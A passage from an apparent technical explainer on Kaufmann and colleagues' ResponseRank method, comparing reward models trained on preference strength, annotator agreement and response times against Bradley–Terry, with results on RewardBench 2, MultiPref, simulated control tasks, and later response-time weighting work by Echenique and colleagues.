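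Kaufmann and colleagues tested how much the gain depends on accurate scores. With accurate scores, longer rankings worked better, though even rankings of two beat Bradley–Terry. When they shuffled the scores of half the comparisons, full-length rankings did worse than Bradley–Terry, while rankings of two were much less affected. When they removed scores, performance declined gradually, and the advantage on RewardBench 2 disappeared once about three-quarters were missing.

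### Fewer pairs but more judgments

The paper reports that agreement matched Bradley–Terry's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer preference pairs, scoring 53.1 against 52.6. But a developer would have to pay for more annotations, because agreement used four judgments of each of about 5,500 pairs, or 22,000 in total. That is 2.8 times as many as Bradley–Terry, which used one judgment of each of 7,846 pairs, before the removal of ties.

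The results for smaller training sets allow a rough comparison at equal cost. With a quarter of the pairs, the agreement variant would use about as many judgments as Bradley–Terry used on the full set. The paper reports results for 20% and 30% of the pairs, so we can take the midpoint:

| Approach | Judgments | RewardBench 2 | Held-out MultiPref pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all pairs judged once, three epochs | 7,846 | 52.6 | 70.9% |
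| Bradley–Terry, all pairs judged once, two epochs | 7,846 | 51.1 | 74.2% |
| Agreement, a quarter of the pairs judged four times | about 7,850 | about 39 | about 75% |

Judging more pairs once each worked far better on new kinds of prompts than judging fewer pairs four times each. On prompts like those in the training data, the repeated judgments did as well or slightly better.

Repeated judgments probably hurt performance less than the 13-point difference suggests. Every run used the same number of epochs, so a model trained on a quarter of the pairs also took a quarter as many training steps. The two-epoch baseline shows that shorter training lowers RewardBench 2 scores. A proper test would tune the length of training for each approach. Even so, the results support spending a limited budget on more pairs rather than on repeated judgments, as does the statistical argument in the previous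 section.

The agreement result matters most to developers who already have several judgments of each pair, for example from quality control. For those who collect one judgment per pair, the relevant result is the small and uncertain gain from stated strength.

### What the response-time result covers

Because MultiPref's recorded times include the extra questions, this experiment tested the total time spent on a comparison rather than the time taken to choose. Total time was almost no help in ranking comparisons by agreement. Within a typical annotator's judgments, the correlation between time and agreement was −0.08. Assuming the two are jointly normal, ranking a pair of comparisons by time, with the shorter time ranked as stronger, would match their order by agreement about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

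Kaufmann and colleagues tried no strata, strata by annotator, and strata by annotator and text length, with 2 to 32 length groups. None of these choices helped much, and some of the small change in results may not come from better control of confounds. Finer strata leave more comparisons alone in their stratum, and a model trained on many of these will move toward the Bradley–Terry result even if the response times are uninformative.

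The version without strata did worse than random order on the held-out MultiPref pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the fastest annotators may have given poor labels, which the method treated as the strongest preferences.

The signals also differed in ranking length and strata, so the scores don't measure exactly how much better a proxy agreement is than response time. The comparison between response time and random order is fairer, since both used rankings of at most two, but its result applies only to total annotation time in one dataset with a complicated interface. Kaufmann and colleagues propose testing simpler interfaces, such as one with only a forced choice, where speed may track preference strength more closely.

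### From reward models to behavior

None of the MultiPref reward models was used to train a language model. Kaufmann and colleagues did use their reward models to train controllers in four simulated tasks, three with walking or swimming robots and one with a car merging onto a highway. They took pairs of short clips from each task and generated the preference from the true rewards. The strength signal was the exact difference between the two clips' total rewards. They trained reward models on 4,000 pairs, then used each one to train a controller with PPO, repeating each setting five times.

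| Task | Reward-model accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Reward-model accuracy, ResponseRank | Final true reward, Bradley–Terry | Final true reward, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 99.5% | 99.8% | 5,084 | 5,345 |
| Swimmer | 94.8% | 97.9% | 21 | 168 |
| Walker2d | 99.6% | 100.0% | 2,532 | 2,364 |
| Highway merging | 84.5% | 84.3% | 11.6 | 12.1 |

ResponseRank led to a higher final reward in three of the four tasks, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all of them. The large gain on Swimmer comes with an interval of ±202. When the researchers added noise to the rewards that generated the preferences and strengths, ResponseRank did better on Walker2d at the lowest noise level and worse at the two higher ones.

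In the highway task, the two reward models were almost equally accurate at every noise level, but the controllers trained with ResponseRank always got more reward. At the highest noise level, accuracy was 71.4% with ResponseRank and 71.2% with Bradley–Terry, while the final rewards were 12.4 and 11.2, with 95% confidence intervals that just meet at 12.0. We would expect this if ResponseRank mainly improved the predicted sizes of the reward gaps. But this is one task with five runs per setting, and the strength signal came directly from the true reward, which human annotators cannot supply.

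### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the ResponseRank experiments by October 2026. Later research on response times has mostly returned to the drift-diffusion model.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, address how to average the preferences of people who disagree, a problem that ResponseRank leaves open. They assume that everyone has the same decision threshold but a different utility gap, and that each anonymous person answers only once. Under these assumptions, they prove that an average of the choices, with weights that depend on response time, equals the average utility gap in expectation, however preferences vary. With a threshold of 1, a choice gets a weight of 3.0 if it took a quarter of a second, 1.0 if it took half a second and 0.16 if it took a full second.

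In the earlier example, 75% of people prefer A by 0.5 and 25% prefer B by 4. The ratio of average choice to average time wrongly favored A by 0.13. The weighted average would correctly favor B by 0.63 in expectation, and the developer wouldn't have to fit separate rewards for different people first.

However, the weights make the method very sensitive to careless answers. A random click after a tenth of a second would get a weight of 9, as much as nine half-second choices combined. When the threshold is unknown, the method estimates it mainly from the fastest answers, so careless clicks can distort that estimate too.

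Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on people's choices between payments at different times. It did about as well as a version given the true threshold, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased regardless of the amount of data. They did not test it on language-model responses, and they note that standard alignment datasets don't yet include response times.
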